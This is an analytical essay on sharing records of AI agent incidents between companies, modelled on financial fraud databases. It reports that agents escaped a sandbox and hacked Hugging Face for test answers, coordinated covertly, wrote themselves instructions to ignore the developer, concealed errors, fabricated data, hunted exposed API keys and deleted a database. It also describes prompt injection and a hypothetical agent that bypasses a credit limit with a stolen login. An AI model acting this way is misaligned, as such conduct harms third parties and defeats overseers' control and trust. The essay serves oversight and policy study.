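# Sharing Records of AI Agent Misbehavior Between Companies: Lessons from Financial Fraud Databases

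## What financial firms share about bad conduct, and why AI agents raise the same problem

Banks, lenders and other financial firms in many countries keep shared records of customers who fail to repay, misuse accounts or commit fraud. One firm files an entry about a customer, and other firms look it up when that customer applies to them. Legislators and courts have spent decades settling who may file, how accurate an entry has to be, and what the person named can do about a mistake.

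In 2026, AI companies began discussing a similar arrangement for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or making purchases, with limited human direction. A few agents have broken into the systems of outside companies. In the best-documented case, the victim could not tell whose agents were responsible, and the company running the agents did not know they had broken in anywhere. Banks have long faced a similar problem.

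### Why one bank's knowledge is worth most to the next bank

A bank that catches a customer using forged documents closes the account and absorbs the loss. It then has little further use for what it learned, because it won't accept that customer again. Knowing about the forgery would save money for the next bank the fraudster approaches, but that bank has no history with the applicant, and the record is in a competitor's files.

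Suppose the fraudster goes on to ten more banks, and each of them, if not warned, can expect to lose £2,000. A warning is then worth up to £20,000 to the ten together. The bank that could give the warning gains nothing from it, and bears the costs of staff time, a possible lawsuit if the accusation is wrong, and helping ten rivals. If those costs come to even £50, a bank that considers only its own finances stays silent. The other banks do the same when they have a warning to give, and all eleven lose money that sharing warnings would have saved at little cost. The common remedy is to let a firm read the shared record only if it also contributes to it.

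According to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, many US banks have been wary of sharing information about suspected fraud with each other because they were not confident that the law would protect them.

Pooling records also helps when nobody has yet identified an offender. Money launderers spread their transactions across banks so that no single bank sees anything odd. When Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed a sharing platform, The Star's *‘Cosmic’ platform for financial institutions to share details* (2023) described the targets as criminals who move money "across an ever-shifting web of accounts". Each bank sees only some of the transfers, so tracing the money requires combining their records. The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI machine learning* makes the same argument about the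 Fintel Alliance, an Australian partnership in which banks, regulators and police work from pooled data.

How much pooling data helps is still an open question, even in finance. Chia (2026), in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*, described a trial in which MAS, the police, the government's technology agency and five banks are testing whether AI models catch more scam transactions when trained on several banks' data. They expect findings in 2027.

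### Four ways of sharing

| Form | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General credit bureau | Lenders send in the repayment histories of their ordinary customers, good and bad. They buy reports on people who apply for credit. | Equifax, Experian and TransUnion |
| Database of account misuse and fraud | Members report trouble such as unpaid overdrafts, false applications and stolen identities. They search the database when someone asks for an account or a product. | ChexSystems and Early Warning Services in the US; Cifas in the UK |
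| Case-by-case exchange | One bank contacts another about a particular customer or transaction. No central store is necessary. | Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act |
| Platform run with a regulator | A public authority provides the channel and sets the thresholds at which banks may share a customer's details. | COSMIC in Singapore |

Members of Cifas, which runs the British database, file the frauds they have confirmed against themselves and can search each other's filings. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, and prevented £2.4 billion in losses. The savings figure is Cifas' own, and nobody can observe how much of that fraud members would have stopped without the database. Members do seem to value it. In a testimonial on Cifas' *National Fraud Database*, Alistair Urquhart, head of fraud at Telefonica UK, said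 the main attraction was "the benefit to my bottom line". Members filed a further 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026. One difficulty is that in most cases the criminal was using somebody else's details, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026).

Section 314(b) works on a smaller scale, between one institution and another. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury issued guidance allowing banks to use it for suspected fraud as well as for money laundering and terrorist financing. The guidance's examples of what they might share include camera footage, internet addresses, and a newly added payee followed by a large transfer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reason for sharing was that banks are often the first to see suspicious activity, and a warning can stop fraud before it spreads.

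COSMIC is the most closely supervised of these channels. It has covered six large commercial banks and three kinds of financial crime since April 2024, according to *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that MAS credits COSMIC with helping banks spot suspicious networks and close a significant number of accounts, and that MAS will add more banks and more kinds of crime over two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS is weighing wider sharing against the risk of "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers who merely look risky.

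### One break-in, with the evidence in several places

An AI agent usually involves more parties than the two in a bank's relationship with its customer. The developer is the company that trains the model behind the agent. The deployer is the company or person that gives the agent its instructions, tools and permissions and runs it. The trace is the log of the agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls (its requests to run a program or use a service) and outputs, and whoever ran the agent normally holds it. An incident is an event in which an agent's conduct caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. The victim may have no connection with the developer or the deployer.

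Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was such a victim in July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, which made it both developer and deployer. It ran the tests with some of its usual safeguards off, in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep agents away from the internet. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents got out of the sandbox, found login details that other people had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July to get the answers to the test. Some of the tasks may have had no answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

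Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, which the company announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, enough to reconstruct the timeline. But it did not know whose agents these were, or whether they ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on one that anybody can download.

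OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity in its research network, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, and told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies had been investigating the same event, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

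So Hugging Face knew about the damage but not who had caused it, while OpenAI had the agents' traces but had not connected them with any damage. There was more evidence elsewhere, because the agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a launching point. OpenAI eventually counted four accounts the agents had entered, on four outside services. Even within OpenAI the evidence was scattered. In late May, one team had seen agents passing notes to each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand that this was going on. Outside researchers went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour because the traces were there, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work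 on its premises.

If Hugging Face had filed the server name and the outside account in a shared record as soon as it found them, and OpenAI had searched that record for its own server names, the two companies could have made the connection sooner, perhaps by days. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI, whose internal network the agents kept moving through until 19 July. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped more. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Sharing between companies is a backup to each company's own monitoring, and is most useful for what that monitoring misses.

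*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at another developer, Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The evidence would initially have been spread across at least five parties: Anthropic, the partner and the three companies.

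### Learning records and screening records

Companies can pool evidence of this kind for two purposes. A learning record is a shared record that members use to find causes and fixes, without judging particular agents or firms. Firms consult a screening record, such as the one Cifas keeps, before deciding whether to deal with someone or something. NASA's aviation safety reporting system is a learning record, in which pilots and others describe what went wrong and analysts look for recurring hazards. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, NASA's system is the model for SAFE, an exchange for agent incidents that an industry alliance has proposed.

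The Hugging Face incident would be recorded differently for learning and for screening. For learning, the useful facts are that the test contained tasks with no known solution, that agents rarely gave up on them, that separate agents found a way to communicate, and that nobody was monitoring their reasoning. Another developer could check its own tests against that list without knowing which company had the accident. For screening, the entry would have to name OpenAI and the two models involved, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to customers.

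A wrong analysis in a learning record leads members to waste effort on the wrong fix, while a wrong entry in a screening record causes someone else to lose an account or a contract. That party needs redress, meaning a way to see the entry, dispute it, and have it corrected or receive compensation.

Candour is another difference, and finance is a poor guide to it. A bank that files with Cifas is reporting what somebody else did to it, while an AI company that files an incident is often reporting on its own product and precautions. The AI company will probably write more frankly if readers cannot hold the entry against it, which is a reason to keep learning from failures separate from judging the companies that report them. That separation is hard to maintain once the entries exist, since a customer who reads about a failure to learn from it can also stop buying from the company.

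### How an agent differs from a bank customer

Screening in finance depends on a person who cheated one bank being the same person when they approach another. That is mostly true of people, but it is doubtful for AI agents.

One model can run as thousands of agents at once, and they may behave differently. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents that found the board wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and took no part. A database entry against "the agent" could refer to one of these copies, all of them, or the underlying model, and a firm would need to know which to decide what to block.

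An agent can also change overnight, because the developer can retrain the model and the deployer can rewrite its instructions or take away its tools. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure when given the same kind of task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI has an interest in this result and measured only one kind of task, but even a far smaller effect would make conduct in one set-up weak evidence about conduct in another. A clean history is equally weak evidence once the developer has updated the model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped running the research model that did most of the damage, so nobody could buy it and a screening entry about it would not have helped buyers.

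Responsibility is also harder to assign for an agent than for a bank customer, who generally answers for his or her own conduct. The fault may lie in the developer's training, in the permissions the deployer granted, or, as in Anthropic's case, in a misunderstanding between two companies. The developer may not even know that the agent exists. If it has published a model's trained parameters, making the model "open-weight", anyone can run a copy on private machines, where the developer cannot observe it.

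AI agents are in one respect easier to investigate than people, because they can leave a written record of their reasoning at each step. A defrauded bank has forged papers and a payment history, but it rarely has a record of the customer's reasoning and has to guess at the rest. OpenAI's investigators could read how one agent noted that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, paused, and then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Companies have more reason to withhold this kind of evidence than any other, because a full trace can contain customers' data, live passwords and a working method of attack.

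## Channels that already carry reports of AI agent incidents

Companies have reasons to keep traces private, but they already report some of their agents' misbehavior. They publish accounts of it, warn other developers, or notify a government when the law requires it. Outsiders collect whatever becomes public. A new shared record would have to draw on many of the same companies and often the same events.

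### SAFE, a draft exchange for agent incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to a shared record for agents, but it is still only a proposal. Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is an industry group that Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance published the draft on 4 August. By then it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), including Visa and Capital One, which are familiar with shared fraud data from their own business. Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft.

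THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists a broad range of proposed members, including model developers, deployers, business customers, security researchers, critical infrastructure operators, and companies that supply hosting, tools or evaluations. That breadth suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where a cloud company and several other outside services each held part of the evidence.

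According to Axios, members would have to report three kinds of event: an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, an AI system breaching confidential information, and an agent continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses, meaning events that could have become incidents but did no harm or ended in time. The duty to report would apply whatever the agent believed. If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of a test, the mistake "may explain an incident", in the draft's words, but the member must still report it. Anthropic's three break-ins would clearly qualify.

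The draft sets these deadlines, of which Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour one:

- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and tell customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where that is appropriate. Security, legal or investigative constraints can hold it back.
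- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

On Monday 20 July, OpenAI learned what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. If the timetable's clock had started then, OpenAI would have owed SAFE a confidential report by 24 July and the public a preliminary one by 19 August. It went public on 21 July, before both dates. The deadlines would have changed little, because the harmful delay came earlier, in the days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

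The rules on evidence might have mattered more. Members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, system logs, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the credentials the agent used, and any human approvals. Reviewers would then examine the model and everything around it, and check whether a cloud, testing or data partner had undermined a safeguard that everyone assumed was working, a situation that closely resembles Anthropic's case. SAFE would use recurring failures to produce recommendations and ready-made tests. The draft's suggestions for agents that stray into real systems include blocking outgoing network connections by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, and stopping it automatically when its permissions are unclear.

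Nvidia's Justin Boitano extended the comparison with NASA's reporting system, telling Axios that the harness (the software around an AI model that runs its tools and observes its actions) is the flight recorder. This conflates two aviation institutions. NASA's system relies on people's own accounts and does not handle accidents. Flight recorders are used in formal accident investigations, which the National Transportation Safety Board conducts in the US. SAFE would ask companies for both the frank accounts that NASA's system collects and the hard evidence of a crash investigation, but without a safe harbor (a legal rule that shields those who report from liability).

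The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE's purpose as "learning rather than blame" and promises independent governance, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could attend, but only as observers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over governance of the whole Open Secure AI Alliance on 2 September. In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and there is no public sign that SAFE had begun taking reports by early December.

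Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the alliance's founders and had not joined when the draft came out. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found no clear reason for their absence and quoted Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, who thought the major developers needed "to be at the table". Some developers are members, including Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models. SAFE could also receive reports about the missing companies' models from deployers, since many members presumably run agents on them. But a deployer has only its own traces. The break-ins in July happened during the developers' own tests, so no customer could have reported what went wrong inside them.

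### What the largest developers tell each other

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent's break-in could fall under any of these categories. The members share this information in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever shared a report of an agent incident.

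The best-known use of the Forum is sharing warnings about attacks on its members. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to warn each other about Chinese competitors that harvest a model's answers to copy its abilities, and that uncertainty about antitrust law limited how much they shared. Like banks' filings to Cifas, these warnings cover what outsiders did, not the reporting company's own failures.

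The same three companies are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a public register where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary history. If the AI companies copied BrokerCheck too, they would be building a screening record, which would be a large addition to the reported plan for a body that sets safety standards.

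### OpenAI's reports on its own models

OpenAI promised rules for disclosing its models' misconduct after outsiders found an episode that it had not made public. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and said that a disclosure framework would follow within weeks (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

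It followed on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers misalignment, which means a model acting or aiming against what people intend, and came with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, summarised them:

- An unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions to itself into the summaries that it used to carry its work forward, including instructions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
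- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, make up missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code on GitHub for API keys, which work like passwords for software services, that people had left exposed. It also tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the earnings data it needed, it invented some.
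- On two occasions, in October and January, models uploaded data and an image from a task to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models used one of OpenAI's internal software stores as a message board, exchanging requests and answers between training tasks that should have been separate.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

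Several of these incidents left no trace outside OpenAI. No victim or customer could have reported the altered summaries or the internal message board, so a shared record would include them only if OpenAI chose to file them. The owners of the exposed keys, however, would have wanted to hear about the search at once. If the October upload was in 2025, the public learned of it about eleven months later.

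The framework should shorten such delays. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI commits to publishing within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and these will generally include complex cases involving third parties. Other companies therefore wait longest to learn about the incidents most likely to concern them, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside the company has a say in the decision.

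This is voluntary and covers one company. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting alone because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

### Public databases and flaw reports

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is public and has collected reports of harm from AI since 2020. People submit links, mostly to news stories, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. Each entry lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties harmed. The database has well over a thousand incidents, some involving agents. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on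 changes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor with more automation. One of its entries, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), names the developer and the model, and attributes the deletions to the model misreading users' instructions and permissions. According to a label on the entry, AI generated both the summary and the reasoning for the entry's classification. That reasoning relies on what a news article "explicitly states". Such an entry may be good enough for counting incidents and spotting trends, but it would be a weak basis for refusing to use a product.

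*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. A journalist can establish that an agent deleted a database, but an investigator needs the agent's trace to find out whether it misread an instruction, followed a malicious one hidden in a web page, or had too much access.

Another channel is flaw reports from people who find a weakness in an AI system, whether or not it has caused harm. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argued that many researchers keep quiet about flaws because they lack legal protection, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. In a longer paper with 32 co-authors, they proposed a standard report, model legal terms to protect researchers acting in good faith, and a coordination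 centre to pass each report to every company it concerns. FLARE-AI provides a structured form for such reports, but a form cannot replace the coordination centre, which would need to know who else is running the affected system.

### What companies must tell governments

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls must do so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, for the incident to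 count.

Thousands of posts on a neglected wiki would hardly meet that standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wanted legislators to expand the laws because companies can stop voluntary disclosures at any time.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. In Congress, a 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would add a federal reporting duty.

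The European Union's AI Act has two relevant duties. The better known, Article 73, may matter less for agents. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for many of them, and the duty has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

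Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model. This is probably the closest existing government channel for a developer whose agents have broken into another company, but it gives other companies no right to read the reports.

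Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to share alerts about serious incidents when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

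### Whether a firm can look up an agent

A company that wants to check an agent before giving it access to its payment system can search the AI Incident Database for the developer or product, look through the OECD's monitor, and read what OpenAI has published about its own models. It may well find something about the underlying model, but it will not find the history of this agent, with the instructions, tools and permissions its deployer has given it, because none of these channels gives individual agents a searchable identity. The confidential channels would not help either, since they exist to warn members, find causes or inform regulators.

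Searching for incidents by model is possible but misleading. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compiled a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by having an AI agent search company documents. The list includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that a developer publishes with a new model), 13 of them about a single model, Mythos Preview. Another three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied two more anonymously. A buyer who counted incidents would conclude that Anthropic's agents were seven times as bad as OpenAI's, but the difference may only reflect how much each company published. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

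Nearly all of these channels are therefore learning records, or supply information to people who want to learn from it. People can use the two public databases for rough screening of companies and products, although neither was built for deciding who gets access to what. The last column of the table covers only protection that comes with the channel itself.

| Channel | Who reports | Who reads | Are parties named? | Legal protection |
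|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members, including developers, deployers and cloud providers | SAFE's reviewers and affected parties; the public sees preliminary reports and recommendations | Yes in confidential reports; companies' own public reports would identify them | No safe harbor |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Other members | Not known publicly | An agreement between members |
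| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Anyone | OpenAI, and often the model | None |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors' review | Anyone | Yes, as alleged developer and deployer | None |
| OECD monitor | Automated collection from news | Anyone | Often, including the model | None |
| FLARE-AI | People who find flaws | Those who receive the form | The affected system | Only what a developer promises researchers |
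| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Developers of the most capable models; providers of high-risk systems | EU and national authorities | Yes, to the authorities | Authorities must keep confidential information secret |
| California SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | State officials | Yes, to the state; California's annual summaries are anonymous | California exempts reports from public-records requests |
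| Paris Call | Signatory companies and countries | Other signatories | Not specified | None |

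## Deciding what counts as misbehavior and what a record contains

Before companies can share records of agent misbehavior, they have to agree on which events to include and how sure a firm must be to report one. British and American banks have chosen different levels of certainty.

### Evidence in Britain, suspicion in the United States

Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set four conditions for a filing. The member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime. Its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". The conduct must fit one of Cifas' case types, and the member must normally have refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of it. Cifas' *The National Fraud Database* lists fraudulent applications, false insurance claims and misused accounts among the cases that members share. The definitions are fairly concrete,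 and one quoted in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5804162* covers applying for an account or policy with "one or more material falsehoods".

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, uses a fuller version of the evidence test. Its 2026 decision *DRN-6276164* requires evidence strong enough that the member firm "could confidently report the conduct of the subject to the police". The firm does not have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. In another decision, *DRN-3619227*, an ombudsman even summed up the standard as reasonable suspicion, but in practice facts have to support the suspicion.

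The 2026 decision shows what kind of facts can support an entry. TSB, a bank, had received several fraud reports about money paid into a customer's account, and the customer had quickly moved the money on. TSB blocked the account and asked for an explanation, but got no reply. More than two years later the customer blamed a lost card and a housemate but gave no evidence, and the ombudsman let the entry stand. In *DRN-5778011*, however, Monese, another account provider, had to remove its entry about a customer. Quinn thought that the customer's "friends" were involved in something improper but called this "no more than a suspicion", and there was too little evidence that the customer knew the money was fraudulent.

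US banks can share information on less evidence. Section 314(b), the law that protects them when they do, requires only a suspicion of fraud, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the June guidance. Banks can share attempted transactions as well as completed ones, even while the activity is going on. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that they can also share raw alerts from the software that monitors transactions. Such an alert might mean only that someone logged in from two distant places, which could be a thief or a customer on holiday.

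The British standard keeps out many false entries but misses more fraud. The Monese filing could not warn anyone about whatever the customer's friends were doing. Warnings also come late, because a member usually has to investigate and turn the customer away before filing. American banks can warn each other in time to stop a payment, but they will spread more suspicions about innocent people. Those people may never find out, because the law also protects a bank that does not tell them.

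The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a true warning saves other firms an amount *B*, that a false one costs an innocent party *H*, and that a suspicion has probability *p* of being correct. Sharing it does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If *B* is £20,000 and a wrongly listed person also loses £20,000 through refused accounts and loans, firms should share only suspicions that are more likely right than wrong. If readers may do no more than take a closer look, and this costs the innocent person £1,000 in delay and trouble, a 5% chance of being right is enough. (True warnings would also be worth less under that restriction, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher.)

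Cifas's second service, the Intelligence Service, follows this logic. Members can send it information that falls short of the filing standard, and Cifas publishes it if the facts link someone to likely misconduct that is continuing or may recur. Readers can use it to direct their investigations, but not to help justify refusing someone a product or a job. Under Section 314(b), however, a US bank may use what it receives to decide whether to open or keep an account, so a mere suspicion can harm a customer more in the US than in Britain.

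### One act with several possible causes

Both systems rely on a firm being able to judge a person's conduct. When an AI agent is involved, the firm can be certain of what happened without knowing what went wrong.

In an invented case, a retailer uses an AI agent to reorder stock, and a lamp supplier has given the agent an account on its ordering system with a credit limit of £50,000. One night the agent tries to order £62,000 of lamps, and the system rejects the order. The agent then logs in with a username and password that the supplier had issued to one of its salespeople. It raises the retailer's limit, places the order, and opens a page showing what three other retailers pay.

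The supplier's logs would look the same under any of these explanations:

- **A flawed model.** The developer's training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that the model treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around.
- **A bad instruction.** The retailer told the agent to get the order placed that night, whatever it took.
- **Planted text.** An attacker hid a message in an email or web page telling the agent to use the salesperson's login. This technique is called prompt injection.
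- **A misconfigured permission.** The retailer meant to let the agent read order confirmations but connected it to the buying team's whole mailbox. The salesperson had once emailed the login to a human buyer there.

Different companies are responsible for the repairs. Several explanations can also be true at once, because a planted message works only if the agent can read it and the model follows it.

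EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, outsiders could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

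### Whether intent should decide what firms report

British banks must not list a customer who took part in a fraud unwittingly. The ombudsman in the TSB case looked for evidence of deliberate fraud. Under the SAFE draft, by contrast, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", as Axios quotes it. The retailer would have to report its agent whichever of the four explanations is true.

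One argument for this rule is that nobody can reliably establish what an agent intended. A model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its actions. The company reading that reasoning is usually investigating its own product and will be tempted to choose the most innocent interpretation.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that companies exploit tests that leave room for argument. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries. When the rules on which defect documents to hand over were unclear, car manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for those same problems. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken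 the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies could similarly avoid reporting an agent's misbehavior by claiming that the agent thought it had permission.

One objection to the rule is that it puts very different events in one category. An agent that an attacker tricked once and an agent that regularly works around refusals would both appear as "unauthorised access", though a customer comparing products would want to tell them apart. Firms may also resent having to report honest mistakes, and large numbers of minor reports could hide the serious ones.

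I think the rule is right for a learning record, because those objections concern how readers interpret an entry, and the entry can describe the circumstances. But one of SAFE's triggers still depends on a state of mind. It applies when an agent keeps probing a live target after its *operator* suspects that the agent has no permission. A company that pays little attention to its agents will suspect less, and so have less to report under that trigger.

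### What investigators need to tell the causes apart

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, presents a framework that borrows from how aviation investigators study human error. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, and contextual factors belong to the particular task and surroundings. Both can lead to "cognitive errors", the framework's term for visible failures in how the agent handled the task. The term does not imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.

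| Kind of cause | What it covers | Most useful data | What to check in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, training methods, the standing instructions (system prompt), and the surrounding software | System documentation, change logs, logs from the surrounding software | Did a recent model update make the agent more persistent after a refusal? |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | The user's request, emails and web pages the agent read, tool permissions and errors | What had the buyer asked for, and why could the agent read that mailbox? |
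| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions | Did the agent miss that the login was someone else's, or register this and use it anyway? |

Reasoning traces and records of actions help with all three kinds. Details about tools mainly help with contextual factors, but investigators who lack them could blame the model for a permission the retailer set wrongly.

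The framework also separates what goes into a report from what a company keeps for investigators. A report should give the exact model and system version, the tools and what they let the agent do, non-sensitive settings, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company should keep complete logs, change histories, and details such as which credentials the agent used and how it got them. In serious cases, investigators may need to rerun the same version of the system to see whether it repeats the behaviour.

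Much of this evidence can disappear quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If the supplier discovered the strange login after six weeks, the developer's copy of the trace might be gone, leaving only the retailer's. Members of a shared record therefore need to start saving evidence when they suspect an event, before they know its cause. They also need to be able to file incomplete reports. Otherwise, a company that keeps poor logs can document few incidents and will look safer than a careful one.

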